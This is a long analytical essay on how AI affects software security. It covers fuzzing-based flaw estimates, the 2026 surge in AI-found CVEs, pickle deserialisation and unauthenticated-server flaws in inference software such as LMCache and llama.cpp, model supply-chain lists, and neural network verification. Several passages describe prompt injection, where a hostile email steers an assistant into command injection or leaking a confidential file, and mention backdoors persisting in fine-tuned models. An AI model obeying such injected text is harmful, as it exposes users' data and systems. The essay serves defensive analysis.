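If a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 tests and 12 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimated probability that the next test will produce a new behaviour is 12/1,000,000, or about one in 83,000. This is because 12 of the million tests produced a behaviour that no other test did, and only those tests would have produced a new behaviour if they had come last.

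If the fuzzer can detect crashes and has found none, any crash must be among the undiscovered behaviours, so the estimated chance that the next test will crash the program is at most 12 in a million. This limits the probability of a crash but not the number of flaws, since the program could still contain one flaw that causes crashes or thousands that are very rarely triggered.

Böhme used a fuzzer called AFL to try the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image decoder that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate fell to 8 in ten million. AFL found no crash in a week.

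A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered paths as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of paths that appeared exactly twice. At 12 hours *f*₂ was 70, so the formula gave about 1,430 undiscovered paths on top of the 4,944 already known. Only 448 more turned up in the rest of the week, and by then the formula predicted 16 more, so the early estimate was about three times too high. Another forecast was too low. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would have reached 71.7% of the code's statements five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that led somewhere new, so its progress can jump, whereas the simple theory assumes that every test comes from the same unchanging source.

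More fundamentally, the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never trigger it, but the estimate will keep falling. The fuzzer also has to detect a flaw when it triggers one, and a tool that checks for memory errors will not detect a user gaining an administrator's powers. A fuzzer would probably have missed Log4Shell for both reasons, because it would have had to put a particular kind of lookup into a log message and then treat the resulting network connection as a failure.

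Computer scientists had doubted for decades that anyone could extrapolate from tests. John Rushby argued in the 1990s that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical systems behave continuously. Software does not, because changing one byte can send a program down a completely different path. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods don't require continuity. This answers Rushby's objection only when later inputs come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker's inputs come from a different one. Böhme therefore describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer, and similar or smaller resources, finds something the tester missed. It does not apply to an attacker who reads the code and works out which input will break it. Statistical forecasts of an AI model's behaviour have the same limitation.

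### The record before 2026

These methods work on an image decoder or a small kernel, but nobody has used them to bound the flaws in a complete operating system or an office network. People who say AI's flaws are uniquely hard to bound may therefore be holding AI to a standard that ordinary software has never met.

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of more than 200 zero-day exploits that their holders had kept private. According to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, the average zero-day stayed secret for 6.9 years, and the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days. RAND also estimated that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of such flaws each year, a figure that *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models find vulnerabilities, still cites. Skilled specialists had collected these flaws for their own use, so the sample may not be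 typical. But it shows that important products could contain exploitable flaws for years without their developers knowing.

Specialists had already argued for more than a decade over whether such flaws are sparse or dense. The security analyst Dan Geer explained that fixing one flaw makes a product noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but hardly changes anything if they are dense. The early evidence conflicted. Eric Rescorla found that people kept reporting flaws in two web servers at a roughly constant rate, which suggested that the supply was not shrinking. Ozment and Schechter studied 15 releases of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code declined, though the median flaw still survived for at least 2.6 years.

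Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claim to have settled the argument with a 622-line program called the Vulnerability Factory. It starts with 11 flaws, and each run adds a new module containing five more. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws, each of which would qualify for its own CVE entry under their reading of the rules, so the total has no upper limit. The proof works because the program keeps producing new code. A product with a fixed amount of code has a finite number of places to repair, and the proof does not show how large that number is.

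### AI-found flaws in 2026

The past record was a poor guide to how many software flaws would be catalogued in 2026. In February FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted 50,000 new CVE entries for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that by April Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks the catalogue, expected 70,135. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

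Microsoft's figures rose even faster. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research group Talos, puts the company's monthly fixes at about 100 before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft fixed more flaws that October than in all of 2020, the previous record year, when it fixed 1,261. The company credits language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). Attackers were known to have exploited only one of the October flaws before the fix.

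CVE counts are a poor measure of how many flaws exist. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Gamblin warned against treating growth in the catalogue as a catastrophe, because the catalogue is meant to give flaws names and more organisations now contribute to it. Ben Edwards, Gamblin's colleague at Empirical Security, added that a flaw gets an entry only after people have reviewed it and coordinated its release. The count therefore depends partly on how many reviewers are available.

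Anthropic's records show this bottleneck more directly. In April 2026 the company gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two dates:

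| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck regards this as a failure, because Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. That criticism depends partly on what counts as a finding. The 37,966 findings are candidates that the model produced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Only 5,087 entries were labelled "disclosed", and that number is a fairer comparison for the 217 fixes. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). By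 the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Even by the newer figure, about seven in eight of the disclosed flaws had no confirmed patch. The 94% also may not hold for the candidates that no outsider has reviewed. The developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had not yet assessed the other nine.

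*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) concludes that the main constraint has moved from unknown flaws to known flaws that nobody has fixed. The difference may be small for a product's users, because attackers can still exploit a flaw while it waits for a developer to fix it.

### Whether the stock is running out

Dontje attributes the surge to people using AI to search decades of old code in widely used products, and expects discoveries to level off and decline once developers have cleared the backlog and check new code with AI before release. Alternatively, the flaws found so far may be only a small share of those that exist.

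*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) offers a simple model that helps to separate the two. Leaving aside flaws that disappear when developers delete or redesign code, the number of unknown flaws *U* changes at the rate

d*U*/d*t* = η − *k*λ*U*,

where η is the rate at which developers introduce flaws, λ is the share of the stock that searchers would find per year without AI, and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds them up. If η is zero, the stock eventually runs out. Suppose instead that developers add 50 flaws a year and λ is 10%. The stock settles at 500, where 50 flaws arrive and searchers find 50. If AI then makes the search five times faster, discoveries jump to 250 a year and fall as the stock shrinks. They end at 50 a year again, with 100 unknown flaws left in place of 500.

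So we should expect an initial surge in discoveries under either account, and a later return to normal numbers would not mean that AI had stopped helping. A long plateau would not prove that flaws are inexhaustible, because *k* rises with every better model. Microsoft's monthly total was still rising in October, so it shows no sign yet of a shrinking stock of flaws, although the rise may partly reflect faster repair.

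A better clue is how often separate searchers find the same flaw. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another independently finds 80, with four on both lists. The first team found 5% of the second team's flaws. If it also found about 5% of all the flaws, the program has roughly 2,000. If 40 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be only 200. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. RAND found a low rate of rediscovery, which suggested a large stock of flaws.

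Rediscovery now seems to be more common. Anthropic is cutting the time it gives developers before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Anthropic did this because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The jump from two duplicates to 1,670 in Anthropic's ledger is further evidence, though some of it may be bookkeeping because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. Searchers who use similar models are also not independent, so they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the stock of flaws look smaller than it is.

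*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) looked for effects on attackers by comparing the large US firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The US firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', and the chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws first. However, the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the increase in disclosures would by itself more than halve the exploited share. The study is good evidence that the US firms found many more flaws, but much weaker evidence that attackers were running short of them.

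Mosk's results on outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws and had no access to Mythos, are more suggestive. Those who had worked only on the US firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. The flaws that ordinary tools could find in the US firms' products may have been becoming scarce, or the researchers may have moved because they expected Mythos to find the flaws first. In the second case, the shift would not be evidence of how many flaws were left.

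Figures on exploitation do not settle the matter either. Dontje reports that the number of flaws known to be under attack grew by 37% in a year when CVE entries grew by 105%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is speeding up both discovery and exploitation, and *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%. VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of entries is closer to Google's figure, because a constant share of twice as many entries means twice as many exploited flaws. None of these figures is evidence that attackers have fewer flaws to use than a year ago.

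A clearer test would keep both the code and the searcher fixed. A developer could run one model over one version of a program, fix the flaws it found, and repeat the search with the same budget. If each search found fewer flaws, the model would be running out of flaws it could detect. If a newer or differently built model then found nearly as many more in the same code, the decline would have reflected the first model's limits, just as a fuzzer's estimate covers only the inputs it can generate. Developers could also publish when each flaw entered the code. If old flaws are running out, a growing share of discoveries should come from code only a few months old.

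## Whether AI's dependencies are worse than those of other software

Much of the code that the email assistant runs on is only a few years old, and its developers change it almost daily. It may have more flaws than older software because nobody has had time to remove them. It may also have kinds of flaws that other software lacks, which would not disappear just because the code got older.

### From the graphics driver to the agent framework

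The assistant's model runs on graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications at once. The firm needs several layers of software to use those chips to answer an email.

| Component | What it does for the assistant | Common outside AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics driver | Lets the operating system control the chips | Yes, in games and scientific computing |
| Python and its standard library | Runs much of the code above the driver | Yes |
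| Image decoder | Turns attached pictures into numbers | Yes |
| ZeroMQ | Passes messages between programs | Yes |
| PyTorch | Carries out the model's arithmetic | Rarely |
| vLLM | Loads the weights and answers requests | No |
| LMCache | Stores intermediate results so that vLLM need not repeat work | No |
| LangGraph, an agent framework | Calls the model and runs the tools it asks for | No |

The firm may have chosen only the last three, and the rest came with them. The top half of the table lists software that other programs also use, with the same flaws. If AI's dependencies are worse, the reason must be the components made for AI or how developers combine the parts.

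Any of these components can also arrive with malicious code in it. In October 2026, attackers put credential-stealing software into a release of LiteLLM, a package that routes requests to models (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*).

### Model files that carry code

A running program's data is spread across memory, so to save it or send it elsewhere, the program has to turn it into a single string of bytes (serialisation). Whoever receives the bytes then has to rebuild the data from them (deserialisation). Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can include function calls. This allows pickle to save almost any Python object, but it also means that the person who wrote the file chooses which functions run on the reader's computer. Those functions run during loading,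 before the program has the rebuilt data to inspect.

PyTorch uses pickle to save models. A file that should hold only numbers can therefore hold a program as well.

Model weights can be stored in a format that doesn't support function calls. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, stores a short description of each array of weights, followed by the numbers. If the description lists an array of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers, the loader calculates that it takes 33,554,432 bytes, checks that the file has that many in the right place, and copies them. Because the format has no way to express a function call, no file can make a correctly written loader run one. A mistake in the loader could still let an attacker in, and the format doesn't restrict how the weights make the model behave.

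PyTorch's developers also tried to make pickle itself safer by adding an option that restricts what a file can call while loading. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a critical flaw that let a malicious file run code even with this option, which people had thought safe. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) lists the same flaw under vLLM, so the mistake in PyTorch also affected the inference server. Formats without function calls avoid this problem because they don't rely on a restriction that has to be right about everything it allows.

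### Why inference servers accept messages without checking the sender

The largest models do not fit in one machine, so the inference server splits the work across several. If a model has 80 layers and the machines exchange results twice per layer, they make 160 exchanges for every token. A security check that added a tenth of a millisecond to each exchange would add 16 milliseconds per token, or eight seconds to a reply of 500 tokens.

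Developers have therefore left the checks out and relied on keeping strangers off the network. vLLM's documentation page *Security* describes traffic between machines as "insecure by default". It adds that PyTorch's system for such traffic has no authorisation, for performance reasons, and accepts connections from anywhere. Even on a single machine, one part of that system listens by default on every network interface, so the operator has to add a firewall.

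Speed explains only some of this. A server could check a machine's identity once, when it first connects, which would add almost no time per token. Habit probably matters too, since researchers wrote much of this software for clusters that only they could reach. Assuming the network is secure is riskier in an office, where an attacker who has taken over one laptop may be able to reach the server from inside. vLLM's maintainers have still relied on that assumption in at least one case. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let attackers run code in clusters using an older version of vLLM's engine. The maintainers decided not to fix it because the old engine was already off by default, and they told users to rely on a secure network.

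Using pickle over an unguarded network connection is especially dangerous because anyone who can send a message can run code. Meta fixed such a flaw in its Llama software in October 2024. The security firm Oligo then found it in inference software from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and in vLLM and SGLang. Oligo researcher Lumelsky called the patterns "nearly identical" in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025). According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, developers had copied code files containing the flaw from one project to another.

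Unsafe pickle deserialization kept appearing in 2026. In February, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported it in the inference server LightLLM. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports it in another server. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described two more cases in SGLang and recommended that maintainers avoid pickle altogether. Agent frameworks have related flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) concerns a part of LangGraph that rebuilt data from outsiders without checking it properly.

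### LMCache and llama.cpp in autumn 2026

The security firm JFrog disclosed a flaw in LMCache on 7 October 2026. LMCache can run as a separate server that several copies of vLLM share. In that mode, it accepted messages without a login and decoded one type of message with pickle before checking what it was. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) dates the first affected version to October 2025, a year after Meta's fix. JFrog rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for servers that other machines could reach.

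By default they could not, because LMCache accepted connections only from programs on its own machine. But operators who followed the project's own example for running it on a cluster opened the server to the whole network, and the official packages ran LMCache with administrator privileges. On the same day, vuln.today's *Lmcache* listed four more flaws in the software, all involving missing authentication.

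No fix existed when JFrog published, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that one was available by 16 October. The developers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data, changed their examples so that the server is closed to other machines, and removed the administrator privileges. None of these changes required an advance in AI. The new format removes this class of flaw from that connection, and the reduced privileges limit the damage if another class remains.

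The flaw in llama.cpp is a memory error, an older type of flaw. The program runs models on ordinary computers and is written in C and C++, which leave it open to such errors. Its optional server, which spreads a model's work over several machines, also requires no login. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that for one unusual kind of request, this server skipped the check that keeps data inside its allotted space, so an attacker could overwrite other memory and perhaps run code. The developers released a fix on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck published the flaw, and nobody had reported an attack.

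NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in this component, in which the server skipped its checks for one special value. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) covers a third, in which the server kept using memory after freeing it. A memory-safe language would normally have prevented all three. The project's documentation had already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network. The warning was fair, but the firm still has to find out whether anyone has switched the component on.

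The speed at which these dependencies change is less familiar. llama.cpp's build number rose by 54 in the three days between two fixes that November. At that rate, the roughly 1,200 builds with the flaw span about two months. The flaw did not yet exist in the summer, so even a careful review of the component then would not have found it.

### The study of 52 models

Liu and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure whether AI's dependencies are worse than those of other software. They listed every Python package imported by the code repositories of 52 openly available language models. There were 482, of which 94 come with Python itself. The researchers found 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages.

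Half of the vulnerabilities were publicly disclosed more than 56.2 months after the first affected release, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Of the 33 models whose repositories included files listing their dependencies, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one dependency version with a known vulnerability.

The 56.2-month figure is based mostly on older software that is not specific to language models. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, or 71%. Django is for building websites and Ansible is for configuring servers. TensorFlow is a machine-learning library, but Google released it in 2015. A single TensorFlow update fixed 117 of the flaws in the sample, so they are hardly independent observations of how long flaws in AI software stay hidden.

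The repositories also date from 2021 on average, before ChatGPT, and hold the code that accompanied a model rather than the inference servers and agent frameworks a firm would use today. Adding newer software might even shorten the median, which is long partly because the code is mature. A program that has existed for two years cannot contain a flaw that has been hidden for five, and LMCache's pickle flaw was about 12 months old when JFrog published it.

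Liu and colleagues took the 39-month figure from Alfadel and colleagues, whose 2023 study covered 1,396 vulnerability reports in 698 Python packages. A later study tends to find longer times because its data include flaws that took longer to disclose. For example, a flaw that entered a package in 2016 and was disclosed in 2024 counts as 96 months, but a study with older data would miss it. To show that AI was the cause of the longer times, Liu and colleagues would have needed to measure ordinary packages of similar age over the same years.

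Nor were these flaws unknown for the whole time. In 68.9% of cases the package's developers had released a fix before the disclosure.

The 75.8% has no comparison figure, and it is less surprising than it looks because any project with a dozen dependencies is likely to have a vulnerable one. The dependency files had about 12 entries on average. If each entry independently had an 11% chance of allowing a vulnerable version, about 75% of files would have at least one such entry (1 − 0.89¹²). The actual rate per entry was 23.2%, which would give about 96% if the vulnerable entries were spread evenly, so they must be concentrated in some files. The count also includes entries such as "version 2 or later" if any version in the range was vulnerable, although someone installing the package today would normally get the newest one. The researchers also acknowledge that a program may include a vulnerable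 package without using the faulty part.

The study is more convincing about concentration and maintenance. More than three quarters of the models used PyTorch, so one flaw there affects most of the field. Only nine of the 52 repositories had any accepted change that addressed a vulnerability. Many were probably research projects that nobody maintained after publication, but a firm that builds on one still relies on unmaintained code. Ordinary software has the same problem, since people continue to download vulnerable versions of Log4j.

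### The study of 295 advisories

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent evidence, 295 security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 by GitHub, the main site for sharing code. All of them mentioned language models or related products, and the affected packages included vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM.

They found no new type of coding weakness. The most common were mistakes that programmers have made for decades: code injection, in which a program runs text from outside as code (24 cases), and command injection and unsafe deserialisation (22 cases each).

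The researchers then drew a random sample of 100 advisories and labelled them by hand, using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The list describes how a system is put together rather than flaws in individual lines of code. Forty-four advisories involved the supply chain, meaning models, data, tools or packages from outside. Twenty involved excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it should, and 18 involved prompt injection. The figures overlap because 37 advisories got more than one label.

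In one recurring pattern, an attacker's text influences the model, the model puts that text into a request to a tool, and the tool passes it to the operating system as a command. This could happen in the email assistant if the file-search tool built a command from whatever search term the model supplied. The weakness is ordinary command injection and the usual fix works, but reviewers have to look for it differently. In conventional code, engineers can often trace which inputs can reach a dangerous function and ignore the rest. With a model in the middle, any word in any email might affect the search term, so the only safe assumption is that any model output could come from an attacker.

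The finding that there are no new weaknesses is weaker than it sounds, because the advisories were already sorted into an existing catalogue, where a new weakness would probably have been filed under the nearest old heading. GitHub's advisories also concern packages of code and seldom cover failures such as a model following instructions in a hostile email, so the sample came from the part of AI systems that most resembles other software. The 44% figure depends on how loosely the "supply chain" label was applied, since every advisory in the sample concerned a package that somebody else might depend on, and nearly all of them could have been given that label. With only 100 advisories, the difference between 20 and 18 is too small to be meaningful.

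### What a bill of materials can list

A software bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that a program can search. Organisations lacked such lists during the Log4j emergency. The list gives each component's name, version and supplier, and often a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. A firm with a good list could have found every copy of LMCache older than version 0.5.6 within minutes.

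Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The email assistant's bill of materials could list vLLM and the graphics driver alongside the model's name, licence and hash, the model it was built from, and the datasets its developer says it used. Thapa and colleagues, in a *SoK* on AI in critical infrastructure, also count labelling pipelines, documents for retrieval, cloud providers and update channels as parts of the AI supply chain, so a full list would be long.

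Some gaps in package lists affect all software. Such a list would not have shown which inference servers contained the unsafe pattern that Oligo found, because it has no separate entry for copied code. It would also be the same whether an LMCache server was closed to the network or its operator had opened it by following the project's example.

Data is harder to list. An entry can name a collection of web pages without identifying who wrote them or who edited them shortly before they were copied. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses change. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the firm can enter only the developer's description of it.

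A model's ancestry is even harder to establish. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can change every weight slightly, giving the file a completely different hash. A description on the sharing site may name the parent, but the person who uploaded the model wrote it. Fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals, so someone with both files can often detect an undeclared parent. This doesn't work for a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because its weights need not resemble the other model's.

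Even a complete record of which AI models were derived from which would be less useful than a list of software versions. OffSeq can state that LMCache is vulnerable from version 0.3.9 up to 0.5.6, because each version either contains the faulty code or doesn't. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, the models derived from it may have kept the backdoor, lost it or kept a weaker form, so somebody has to test each one.

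### Immature, or different in kind?

The evidence suggests that the flaws in the code come from immaturity rather than from anything particular to AI. Pickle on an open connection, missing logins and unchecked memory are old mistakes with known remedies, and LMCache's developers applied several of those remedies within days of publication. Nothing about a language model requires its server to decode messages with pickle. The same flaw kept appearing from 2024 to 2026, which is discouraging, but web developers also took more than a decade to make SQL injection rare.

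A model and its data differ in kind from software dependencies. A firm can pin a version of PyTorch, read its code, look up its known flaws and install a repaired release. It can also pin a model file, but it cannot read the weights as it would read code, and there may be no agreed list of flaws and no repaired release. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, found signs of this difference in developers' discussions. They used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub and read a sample of 753. Dependency conflicts and unsafe deserialisation were among the most frequent problems. Problems with models and data, such as harmful output and leaks of sensitive information, often had no concrete solution.

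So the firm should expect the code beneath its assistant today to be worse than a mature web server's, though nobody has measured by how much. A fair measurement would match AI packages with other packages of the same age, language and purpose (such as an inference server with a young database server), search both with the same tools and budget, and compare the flaws found per thousand lines. If AI packages did no worse in that comparison, their youth would explain the gap with mature software. Researchers could also follow the same AI projects for several years. Missing logins and unsafe deserialisation should become rare in projects that survive and hire security staff if youth is the cause. If those flaws stayed common, something about AI would have to be the cause, perhaps the constant pressure for speed.

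Researchers could test whether the combination of parts matters by counting the new advisories whose flaws an attacker could not exploit if ordinary code replaced the model. LMCache's flaw would not count, since it doesn't involve a model, but the search tool's might. If the share of flaws that need a model grew even as coding mistakes declined, better-written dependencies would not be enough to make AI systems as safe as other software.

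## Whether a model can be inspected or verified as code can

When llama.cpp's developers fixed their server in November 2026, they could identify the mistake, a skipped memory check. People reviewing source code can find the faulty line, the cause of the fault and the rule that the line broke. Knowing the cause helps them work out the repair, and a second reviewer can confirm both independently.

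Suppose instead that the email assistant has followed instructions in an email and sent out a confidential file, and the firm asks a reviewer to find the fault in the model. The reviewer can read every weight, say 70 billion of them, and repeat every multiplication behind the mistake. But a large share of the weights each contributed a little to it, and the same weights also produce the assistant's good answers. None of them is wrong on its own, because no single weight has a specified correct value.

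Researchers have tried to get around this with formal verification and interpretability. Formal verification aims to prove that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in some range. Interpretability aims to work out what a model's internal computations do.

### Proving a rule about a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

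In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU nodes, takes the paths of the aircraft and a nearby intruder as input, and advises whether to turn. They proved, for example, that a network will always report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. The proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, including those nobody has tested.

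Such proofs are difficult because each ReLU node has two cases. Suppose a tool must prove that a tiny network that outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each node can reach 1, so a tool that bounds them separately can show only that the output is at most 2. If the tool splits the problem at *x* = 0, one node is zero in each half and the other is at most 1, which proves the output stays below 1.5. But *n* nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and for 300 nodes that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

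The tool Reluplex puts off most of this splitting. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, letting some nodes temporarily hold impossible values and correcting them as it goes. It splits a node into two cases only when corrections are not enough. Reluplex worked on networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but it can still be extremely slow in the worst case because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

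A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds solutions efficiently in every case. To check an input that supposedly breaks the rule, it is enough to run the network on it. The NP-complete problem 3-SAT shows why finding such an input is hard. It asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause fails only if *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, and a node that computes ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other. A network that adds up one such node per clause outputs 0 exactly when all the clauses hold. Extra nodes can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A tool that could always decide quickly whether some input gives 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly too.

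### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Solving a problem means either proving the rule or finding an input that breaks it. As in the example above, α,β-CROWN calculates limits on what the nodes can output and splits the problem where those limits are too loose.

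| Network | Weights | Rule to prove or disprove | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around some reworded sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right for a range of flight paths | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture leave its label alone | 123 of 200 |
| Medium-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 177 of 200 |
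| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them leave the label alone | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verification depends on the range of inputs and the design of the network as well as its size, so the last row doesn't show that small language models are within reach. Today's language models are transformers, which calculate how much each token should draw on the others. This involves multiplying computed numbers together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The people who proposed the competition's problems had made the transformers small by cutting down their layers. A language model with 70 billion weights is more than 900,000 times larger than those transformers.

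Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These proofs are hard to assess because the problems' proposers had already removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems. They can check a counterexample by running the network, but they do not yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the guarantee depends on assumptions about the layers beneath the network, as seL4's does.

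Verification tools may improve quickly. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But a better verifier still needs a rule to prove. "The intruder is far away" can be written as a range of distances, but no range of the model's input values expresses "the email contains an instruction that the employee did not want followed."

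### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the weights at all, so it works for a classifier of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add random noise to many copies of an input, and run the classifier on each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often. They proved that this answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

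R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers. σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number. pA is a lower limit on the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below *z*. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value of *z*.

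Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. Multiplying their difference, 4.652, by σ/2, or 0.25, gives R of about 1.16.

The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie in the direction of the move. With two possible labels, a move of length *d* then cuts the probability of the leading label from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/σ). After a move of 1, this probability is Φ(2.326 − 2), or 0.63, so the label is still the more likely one. At 1.16 it falls to one half, and beyond that the other label can become more likely. Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger R, so a stronger guarantee requires knowing more about the classifier.

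If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a change of distance 1 could alter one pixel by all 255 of the usual brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by eight steps each. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the noise level that worked best for a distance of 1, the smoothed classifier labelled 57% of photographs correctly, including 37% for which it also had a guarantee out to that distance.

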